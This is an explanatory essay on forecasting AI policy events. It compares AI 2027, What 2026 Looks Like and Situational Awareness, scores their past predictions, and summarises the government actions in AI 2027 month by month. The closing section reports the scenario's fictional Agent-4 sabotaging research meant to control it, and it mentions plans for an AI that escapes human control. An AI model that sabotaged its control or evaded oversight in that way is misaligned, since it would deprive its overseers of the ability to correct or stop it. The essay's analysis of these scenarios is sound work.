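# Forecasting AI policy events under fast AI progress

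## What a dated forecast of AI policy contains

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the White House creates a joint committee of officials and company managers in October 2027 to oversee the leading American AI developer. The scenario also includes the trigger, a memo that a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*, and the legal route, an expanded defence contract.

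The committee is an example of a policy event, a datable act by a government or an AI company that changes how people develop or use AI, such as a law, an order, a contract, a pause or a treaty. The whole work is a scenario timeline, a dated sequence of future events in which the writers intend each step to follow from the earlier ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story. Lifland explained the motive in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk. He said that many people had argued that AI might escape human control but had not worked out what that would look like, and that a concrete story gives readers something definite to dispute.

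A forecaster who works in probabilities would first write resolution criteria for the same committee, which are rules fixed in advance for what counts as the event having happened. They would settle, for example, whether advisory seats count and whether a committee that never meets does. She would then assign a probability, such as 15% by the end of 2027. The writer of a scenario timeline instead commits to one path and gives most steps no probability. Lifland described the aim as the most plausible story with that much detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, and he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire in it.

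A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming another has happened, such as the chance that an oversight committee is set up if a damaging memo leaks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional questions to officials because an unconditional forecast of 20% gives them little information about whether their own decision would change the odds.

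A scenario timeline also differs from a recommendation. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and does not endorse many of its characters' choices. Other writers start from a policy they favour and test it with a method called scenario scrutiny. They write a detailed story in which a government adopts the policy and look for where the story stops being plausible.

Planners who want to prepare for several outcomes write a set of alternative futures, which are contrasting scenarios presented with no claim about which will happen. *AI 2027* has a single branch point, a decision at which a scenario timeline splits into two or more continuations. There, the oversight committee must choose whether to race on or slow down. The team found the racing ending more plausible, and Lifland told AXRP that they added the other partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than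 they were.

### How a policy event gets its date

A forecast of when a policy event will happen starts from a capability premise, the assumption about what AI systems can do by which date. Someone in government then has to learn of the capability before the government can react, and this may be delayed because a company may use its best system in-house for months before selling it. In *AI 2027*, the company briefs the National Security Council, the President's forum for defence and foreign policy, because the executive branch is the only body that could stop it and would resent finding out on its own. This is a guess about incentives, and a company that expected officials to seize its project might decide not to tell them.

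The official who learns of the capability needs both a motive to act and the legal power to do so, but often the people with the motive are not the people with the power. In the story, the weaker AI companies badly want rules that would slow the leader but cannot get them, while the President could consider taking over the leader but lets his advisers talk him out of it. Even when an official has both motive and power, acting takes time. The response lag is the time between a shock or capability milestone and the government's response to it. Foreign governments and competing companies then respond, and each response can trigger another policy event.

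Writers use tabletop exercises to explore motives and reactions, which are hard to infer from trend lines. In these role-plays, participants act as governments and companies and decide turn by turn how to respond to events. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*.

An invented case shows the whole chain. Suppose that in March 2028 an American company has an AI system that can break into the control software of electricity grids without human help. The company wants to keep selling to the Pentagon, so it briefs the National Security Council in April. Officials there fear that a foreign customer could rent the system and use it to attack American utilities, which gives them a motive to act. The Commerce Department has the power to act because it licenses sensitive exports, but its lawyers take until June to decide whether renting out a model over the internet counts as an export. Drafting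 and lobbying take until August, when the department issues a rule barring foreign customers from using the system without a licence. The response lag is five months. In October China cuts off sales of a metal that American chipmakers need.

Every later date in this chain depends on the capability arriving in March 2028. If it arrives a year later, adding a year to the rule's date gives August 2029, but a new presidential term begins in January 2029, so the people in power, and perhaps their motives, may have changed by then. If the capability arrives on time but the company stays silent until a newspaper finds out in July, officials would face public anger as well as a security problem, and might act within weeks and more harshly. A forecast can therefore be right about the technology but wrong about the date or kind of policy event.

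### The legal instruments

Six American policy instruments recur in these forecasts, including the four defined here. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the next President can revoke it. A defence contract is an agreement to supply the Pentagon with goods or services, and it can require the supplier to follow security rules that no statute imposes. An export control bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. In AI forecasts, the goods are mostly advanced chips and the buyer is mostly China. A security clearance is the government's permission for a person to see classified information. If a contract requires clearances for work on a model, officials gain influence over whom the company employs.

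The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The government routinely uses it to move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Officials in *AI 2027* draw up a plan to go much further and use it to take datacentres from the weaker companies and give them to the leader. Nationalisation means the state takes outright ownership or control of a company.

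A careful author will consider how much resistance each of these instruments meets when picking one for an early date. A company agrees to a contract because it wants the business and the goodwill, so the government needs no new law and risks no lawsuit. This makes a contract a sensible choice for the October 2027 committee. But contracts work only with companies that want to sell to the government or fear the consequences of refusing.

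### Why a story can run earlier than its authors expect

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think that the team expected superhuman AI in that year. On 22 November 2025, the team added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date that is as likely to be too early as too late.

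The mode and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of AI milestones can have a long tail of late dates, because a milestone can't arrive before today but could be decades away. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later decades. Her mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but her median is 2030, when her cumulative probability first passes 50%. A story set in her most likely year would place the milestone three years before her median.

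*AI 2027* kept 2027 as its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human experts across the board), even though Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were later when it was published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median at 2027 when the work began and 2028 at publication, and Lifland's at 2031 at publication. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's drafts, gave two reasons for keeping the date: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, and it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was.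 The AI Futures Project calls that comparison wrong.

Writing a scenario one step at a time can also make its dates too early. In a forum thread, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one commenter pointed out that an author who keeps asking what is most likely to happen next will underestimate the most likely end date. For example, if each of three independent stages most often takes two months but averages four because it sometimes drags on (a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 2), adding the most likely durations gives six months, but the most likely total is ten. Government response times are skewed in the same way, because a government cannot act before it has cause and can put off acting for years.

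The same habit also makes a story too calm. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a wild event with a 3% chance in any month. An author who picks the likeliest outcome each month will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. He thought the team had probably included too few surprises.

### Where the capability premise stands

The capability forecasts in circulation at the end of 2026 refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project has mostly tracked the automated coder, an AI system that can do all the coding work of an AI company. *AI 2027* uses a somewhat more demanding version, which it calls a superhuman coder. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead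 and colleagues, 2026) turned to two stronger milestones and moved their dates much earlier. At the other end of the range, the RAND report collects forecasts from a large survey of AI researchers and from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast.

| Forecast | Milestone and definition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's update | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
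| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, as Sarma and colleagues report it | "Weak" and "strong" AGI, by the site's own capability thresholds | About five years from 2025 |
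| Survey of AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour, which also requires that employers adopt the machines | Median 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions. The two survey dates are 69 years apart even though they come from the same survey, and Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. (Language models did the primary drafting of that report, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.) The survey is also old for this field, since its respondents answered in 2023, before any of the systems that drove the 2026 revisions.

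The early dates rest on extrapolation. In the simplest version, from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and so leads to the spring of 2028. The three also derive a doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, which gives late 2027, but they suspect that the staff overrate their own speed-up. In a separate check, real progress was about 75% as fast as the pace in *AI 2027*, which pointed to mid-2027.

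The evidence changed in November, when METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on the pace of work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues judged that this speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Their extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Such a system could also replace human coders, which would imply an automated coder in 2027.

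This relies heavily on one report about one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), accepts the report's main result but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for extrapolation. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that the tasks AI completes in daily work are far shorter than the forecasts project, and that the gap widened between June and October. His data and METR's cover different companies and measure different quantities, so neither refutes the other. Together, they leave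 2027 as a serious possibility but not a safe assumption.

The premise has also changed. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and later in 2026 he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher within months. An author who redated every policy event at each revision would have moved the oversight committee to a date years later and then to an earlier one.

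Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's capability dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Lifland and colleagues admit that they had not been clear about this before. A policy forecast can use such a date as the premise for its first policy event. If that event is a pause or a limit on computing power, the later capability dates no longer hold, and the forecaster has to estimate how much the policy delays them.

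## Two earlier forecasts: What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had published one scenario timeline, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote it in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, for a workshop on detailed stories about the future of AI. Almost all of the period it covers has now passed.

He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had really happened and wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. At each step he asked what would happen next. Several times his answer seemed implausible to him, but he kept it because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

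He based his technology forecasts on existing trends, starting from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of computing costs and assuming somewhat faster progress. He later said in an interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he had mostly worked out the obvious next step from existing technology. Government behaviour has no comparable trend to follow, and the obvious next step for a regulator is often to do nothing.

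### Scoring the policy claims

What 2026 Looks Like makes nearly all its claims about policy in the sections on 2024 and 2026, and hardly mentions governments in those on 2022, 2023 and 2025. Many of these claims describe conditions, such as gridlock, rather than the government actions a policy forecast would name.

The most systematic grading is *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), in which one reader scored 35 claims from the first three years. The yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong, although the published totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6. The share of fully correct claims fell from seven of nine in 2022 to seven of sixteen in 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mainly on intuition, and had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society. Neither this evaluation nor the interview grades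 policy claims separately, but together with the public record they support the scores below.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Campaigners use AI-driven persuasion to reduce vaccine hesitancy | The 2025 grader overlooked the claim | Ungraded |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 | Right, but about two years late |
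| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Factories ran late and the shortage worsened | Wrong |
| 2024 | Russia and political campaigns use AI propaganda on a huge scale | Kokotajlo concedes that he largely missed here | Mostly wrong |
| 2024 | Online censorship keeps growing in the West | American technology companies became less willing to police opinion | Wrong for the US |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the presidency | Donald Trump won | Wrong |
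| 2024 | China's leaders privately bring forward their timetable for taking Taiwan | Outsiders cannot observe this | Impossible to score |
| 2026 | Countries adopt patchy, poorly enforced rules against AI propaganda | Many American states passed separate laws on election deepfakes | Broadly right on the patchwork |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four political territories | Left and right still share large platforms | Wrong |
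| 2026 | Polarisation leaves Western governments unable to act | Governments have been slow, but the cause is doubtful | Partly right |
| 2026 | A new chip shortage begins | The old one had never ended | Half right |

Kokotajlo's best-known correct forecast is of the export controls. He wrote that by 2024 China and the United States would be in a "full-on chip battle". This described 2024 correctly, but Collier and *Introducing AI 2027* both read 2024 as the predicted start date and judge it too late. He named the policy instrument and the target country but not the agency, the banned chips or the motive. The United States had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei when he wrote, so he was extrapolating from an existing conflict.

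His forecast of chip supply was much worse. The 2025 grader counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make AI-relevant chips, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how fast companies could build factories. The error also affects the policy forecast, because an export ban does more damage when the buyer cannot easily find chips elsewhere.

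The propaganda forecast was the most consequential miss because so much of the later story depends on it. In the 2024 section, political campaigns train AI systems to shift opinion polls. By 2026, the resulting polarisation has split the internet, prompted the patchy regulations and produced politicians too divided to govern. Each year's forecast builds on the last, so an early mistake carries forward, and counting each consequence as a separate miss would exaggerate how many mistakes Kokotajlo made.

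Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when technology companies' moderation seemed to favour the left and conservatives seemed likely to leave their platforms. Instead, many companies became more neutral and some backed Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo is still very uncertain about the scale of AI propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

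The prediction of gridlock holds up better. In March 2026, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* judged that governments were failing to prepare for AI's effects on biological security, cybersecurity and jobs. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that almost three years passed between ChatGPT's launch and SB 53, a California law requiring AI companies to be more transparent. Kokotajlo attributed the gridlock to AI propaganda, but neither article blames propaganda for the delay.

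"What 2026 Looks Like" omits some of the most important policy events of the period. It leaves out the major Senate hearings on AI, the meeting of world leaders to discuss it, and companies' voluntary safety commitments to the White House, all of which happened in 2023. The story has no general law on AI, although the European Commission had proposed the AI Act four months before Kokotajlo published. It also has no security rules for AI companies and no military contracts, so it includes nothing like the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. These omissions are odd because, in the story, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and the stock market is booming by 2026, yet no Western government seems to ask what the technology means for national security.

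Any particular law is unlikely in any given year, so writing a forecast step by step encourages such gaps. It leaves out surprises for the same reason.

### Why the story stopped at 2026

Kokotajlo posted the first five years to get feedback before writing about 2027 and beyond, but he never finished the rest. He later explained in a comment that the next instalment was also hard to write because AI took over the world in his draft of 2027. His median date for advanced AI was about 2029 at the time, and he worried that readers who expected it decades later had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading.

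OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post appeared, which limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo expected the gridlocked governments of 2026 to be about a year from losing control of the world to AI. He was therefore predicting that governments would remain passive until very late, which is a stronger claim than predicting a few years of slow regulation.

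### Aschenbrenner's route to a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made nearly the opposite prediction in June 2024. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness* forecasts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The chapter that sets this out, *Situational Awareness*' *IV. The Project*, gives overlapping dates:

- **2025–26:** AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Soaring share prices force people to pay attention.
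- **2026–27:** Officials become frightened and begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
- **Late 2026 to 2028:** The project gets under way. The leading companies agree to merge their efforts, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power. By 2027–28, AI agents also start to automate software engineering and other office work.
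- **2028–30:** AI systems speed up AI research and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people.

Several shocks could push officials to act. An AI system might help a novice make a biological weapon, or might hack critical infrastructure without human direction. The government might discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading American AI companies, or that Beijing has begun a large AGI programme. Aschenbrenner's forecast does not depend on which comes first, because he expects any of them to lead to the same outcome.

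He says this need not mean literal nationalisation. The companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. He expects them to join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, so that the project is not hidden from Congress as the atomic bomb was.

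### Why he thinks the government will have no choice

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. He believes superintelligence could make the existing American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that a government that understood this would not let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command such a weapon. In his view, courts, elections and military law have restrained the use of force for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test.

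Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A spy who copies the weights has effectively stolen the model. Protecting them would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built for classified material, and guards at the datacentres. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026 at the latest.

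Aschenbrenner dismisses ordinary regulation because he thinks AI progress will be too fast for it. Once AI is improving itself, he expects conditions to change every week. For example, safety tests on a new model might give ambiguous results while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the previous one, and someone would have to decide within days whether to delay the next training run by three months. Aschenbrenner doubts that a regulator writing standards could make such a decision, though he admits that a government project might also make it badly. He adds that the United States would need control of the technology to build an alliance and stop hostile states from developing their own.

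Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, a prediction of what the government will do. Yet most of these points are reasons why it *should* act. Governments often fail to act in their own interests, so he needs a further reason to think that this one will, and he draws it from history.

### Testing the two analogies

His model for the project is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Some physicists saw that a bomb was possible well before officials did, and the government at first acted slowly and provided little money. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter to the President and a full-scale effort. The parallel holds well on this point, because specialists have again warned of a dangerous technology before most officials took it seriously. A slow start would not rule out a large programme later.

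The comparison is weaker on ownership. In 1941 there was no commercial market for atomic bombs and no company was close to building one, so the government had to create the industry. AI companies already have customers, investors and datacentres, and may not need public money. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of national income at their peak. That would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly what investors had committed annually to Stargate, a private datacentre project. The full atomic effort also began in the month the United States entered the Second World War, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast requires officials to act on a similar scale in peacetime.

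One of its own examples points to a less drastic outcome. Situational Awareness notes that the B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, and Boeing built it as a private contractor. The US government got its most expensive weapon of the Second World War without merging the aircraft companies.

Aschenbrenner compares the speed of the change to the American response to Covid-19 in early 2020. In late February the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to the theatre. Within weeks much of the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. This shows that the American government can ignore an exponential trend and then respond dramatically, and that its divisions in quiet times don't reliably predict how it will behave in a crisis.

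But the pandemic threatened everyone at once and brought a stock market crash, which Aschenbrenner credits with making people take it seriously. He expects a stock market boom to make people take AI seriously, but a boom also gives investors, workers with pensions and politicians a reason to leave the companies alone. A catastrophe caused by AI would be more like the pandemic, so how well the comparison holds depends largely on whether one of the frightening demonstrations he predicts causes real harm.

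The pandemic response also left companies in private hands. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes how the government used the Defense Production Act to redirect medical supplies, usually by making it profitable for companies to do what it wanted. The episode is therefore good evidence for forecasts of emergency spending and orders to industry, but not for forecasts of a merged national laboratory.

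Both analogies also suffer from selection bias, because Aschenbrenner chose cases in which the government eventually took extraordinary action. To estimate the probability of such action, a reader would also need cases in which officials never acted on the warnings.

### Could Washington settle for less?

The most direct rival forecast is that the government will gain control piece by piece. *Soft Nationalization*, a forum post on how Washington might control AI companies, calls accounts of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", partly because the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding. It instead predicts a growing set of controls, with full nationalisation as a last resort. In a reply under the post, one of its writers distinguishes ownership from control and suggests that the government wants only certain kinds of control. For example, it could vet the staff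 who handle model weights and block sales to China while leaving a company free to run its consumer business.

Aschenbrenner could answer that he has already allowed for contracts and joint ventures. That would make the two forecasts more similar, but his harder to test. If a few defence contracts and some security clearances count as "The Project", he is very likely to be right. His bolder claims are that the leading companies will merge their efforts, that the core researchers will move to a secure site, and that Congress will pay for much of the computing power. Resolution criteria based on those three events would distinguish his forecast from soft nationalisation.

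His better reply is that partial security controls may work against ordinary theft but fail against a state that makes stealing the weights its top priority. If officials concluded this, they would have a reason to tighten control after each breach, and these piecemeal steps could lead to something like his project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American AI company, but warns that a national project would be difficult to set up and secure.

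Other critics dispute how much there is to protect. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks Aschenbrenner wrong for predicting that open-source AI would fade. It puts the best Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, three to six months behind the leading private ones. If a rival can soon download something almost as good, locking up the weights delays that rival only briefly, and the case for a secret government project weakens. A commenter objected that the gap is still wide enough to matter and that investors are betting heavily on it. The scorecard's author, who relied substantially on Claude for research and drafting, conceded that the prediction did not miss by a huge margin.

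The race with China is also disputed. In the discussion of *How did Leo do*, a March 2026 evaluation of the essay, one reader saw no evidence of an arms race or of state-sponsored theft of model weights. Another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but that Beijing was holding them back by discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. The lack of a known theft is weak evidence, because spies try to avoid detection. Beijing's treatment of chip imports is stronger evidence against a race, since a government racing to build AGI would want as many advanced chips as it could get.

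Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI arrives later, the government project probably will too.

By mid-2026 there was no such project, and the scorecard left the prediction open because its deadline had not passed. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had nevertheless formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analysed a government takeover of AI development as a scenario worth preparing for, while noting that private companies still did most of that work with little oversight. The Pentagon's clash with Anthropic then brought the possibility of a takeover to wider public attention. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the answer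 will depend on how officials perceive the risk and whether AI advances suddenly.

### One year at a time, or one destination

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* predicts that Western governments will be paralysed in 2026, while Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that by 2026 or 2027 American officials will be frightened and about to launch the largest defence project in the country's history. The forecasts differ partly because the two men used different methods.

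Kokotajlo worked forward from the present without choosing an ending in advance. This made his story easy to check, because readers could compare each year with what happened. It also made the story vulnerable to early errors, as the propaganda forecast showed, and gave him little reason to include an abrupt change in government behaviour.

Aschenbrenner argued that many paths lead to one outcome. His forecast could therefore be right even if he is wrong about any single trigger, but this also makes it seem more certain than it is. If three independent shocks each have a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is about 88%. For the project to follow, officials must then decide that AI is a decisive military technology, prefer a merged project to contracts and rules, and persuade Congress and the companies to go along. If each of those steps has a 70% chance,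 given the ones before it, the probability of the project is only about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the predicted response can be unlikely even when a shock is very likely.

*AI 2027* combines elements of both forecasts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues again wrote a step-by-step scenario, but in this one the American government recognises the importance of AI in early 2027 and draws the AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors.

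## AI 2027: government and company actions month by month

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies: OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, from Agent-0 in 2025 to Agent-4 in September 2027, and each does more of the company's research than the last. The scenario branches in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be working against the people who built it.

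The table lists the main policy events up to that decision, with the reasons that the story supplies.

| Date | Policy event | Reason in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research around DeepCent | Export controls have left China short of chips, and Communist Party hawks fear losing the race |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon signs a contract with OpenBrain; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | The Pentagon wants help with cyber operations, data analysis and research; the public fears for its jobs |
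| February 2027 | OpenBrain briefs the White House on Agent-2 | Only the executive branch could stop the company |
| February 2027 | The President reads a memo on nationalisation but only adds security rules to the contract | Advisers from the technology industry warn against a takeover |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks | China's weaker models are slowing its research; the President wants to sabotage DeepCent |
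| May 2027 | OpenBrain's staff need security clearances; the UK's AI Security Institute learns nothing about the new models | Staff can pass on research secrets by word of mouth; the British agreement covers only models released to outsiders |
| July 2027 | Rival American companies lobby for immediate regulation and fail | They can no longer compete, but OpenBrain has the President's support |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip export controls, plans to use the Defense Production Act and discusses an arms control treaty | AI now does most AI research, and officials fear that a six-month lead could decide a war |
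| October 2027 | After a leak, Congress issues subpoenas and the White House creates the Oversight Committee, which splits 6–4 | Officials fear the AI itself, OpenBrain's growing power and job losses |

### From a contract to a committee

In AI 2027, China acts first. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, from a mixture of smuggled chips, older foreign ones and domestic ones about three years behind the best. Its leader distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing, but the hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He orders the AI companies to share their findings. Over the next year their best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, and more than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Pooling the chips makes the most of a small supply and later makes them harder for the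 United States to attack.

The Pentagon's first contract with OpenBrain is modest, and slow procurement limits its results. A footnote to *AI 2027* specifies an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which avoids much of the usual procurement rulebook, with a "DX" rating, which gives an order priority with suppliers. The *AI 2027* team picked this route to be concrete and was not at all confident that the government would choose it. The contract matters mainly because officials later use it to introduce the security rules of February 2027, the clearances of May and the committee of October.

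By February 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and the company keeps the model in-house. Apart from Chinese spies, about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 in the government know what it can do. OpenBrain briefs those officials partly because they would be angry if they found out later, but it also hopes for favours. AI 2027 lists these in its footnotes: less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state AI laws, and perhaps measures to slow OpenBrain's competitors.

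Agent-2's hacking ability interests officials most, because thousands of copies could find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. A staffer's memo sets out the President's options, from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers, who lead technology companies, warn him not to ruin a valuable industry, and he only adds new security requirements to the contract.

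In AI 2027, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights from 25 servers, one piece from each, in under two hours. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already cut its main datacentre off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

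Much of the later politics depends on the theft. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 but only two months behind by August 2027, and in October opponents of a pause cite this two-month gap as a main argument. If the President had imposed the security rules early enough to stop the theft, a pause would have looked much less risky.

In May the government tries to stop OpenBrain's employees from passing on what they know, since they go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The contract now gives everyone who works on its models two months to obtain a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles, as do some AI safety sympathisers, who officials fear might become whistleblowers. The company can spare them because AI does so much of the work. Even so, one spy keeps reporting to Beijing until August,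 and a whistleblower leaks the memo in October.

The British government hasn't been told about Agent-3, OpenBrain's newest system. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outside customers, and it uses Agent-3 only in-house.

In July the weaker American companies release systems nearly as good as OpenBrain's were in January, and ask for regulation. OpenBrain responds by selling a cheaper version of Agent-3. It gives outside testers the model only a week before release. One of them finds that, after some retraining, the model can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights might destroy civilisation. Yet no official blocks the release, apparently because the model is very hard to misuse while it stays on OpenBrain's servers. This inaction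 is perhaps the most surprising in the story, since the government already knows that China has stolen one set of weights.

By August, AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster. Officials can no longer dismiss AI as the equivalent of good assistants, as they could when the speedup was two or three times. AI is also deeply unpopular, so the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on winning the race. It tightens export controls, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections and taps the phones of its staff, which exposes the last spy. To build goodwill in case of a conflict, it gives America's Five Eyes intelligence allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to Agent-3.

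Officials also prepare for the possibility that America loses its lead. One option is to use the Defense Production Act to take over the weaker companies' datacentres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon also plans strikes on Chinese datacentres, to be used as a last resort. A smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.

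Diplomats discuss a treaty in the same month. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and nuclear agreements offer a model for inspection, but American officials would rather extend their lead than give it up in a treaty. China has 10% of the world's computing power and American companies have 70%, so China has more to gain from a halt. Its overtures produce no agreement.

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research meant to control it. Their memo reaches the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing the company's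 chief executive, but backs down when employees protest.

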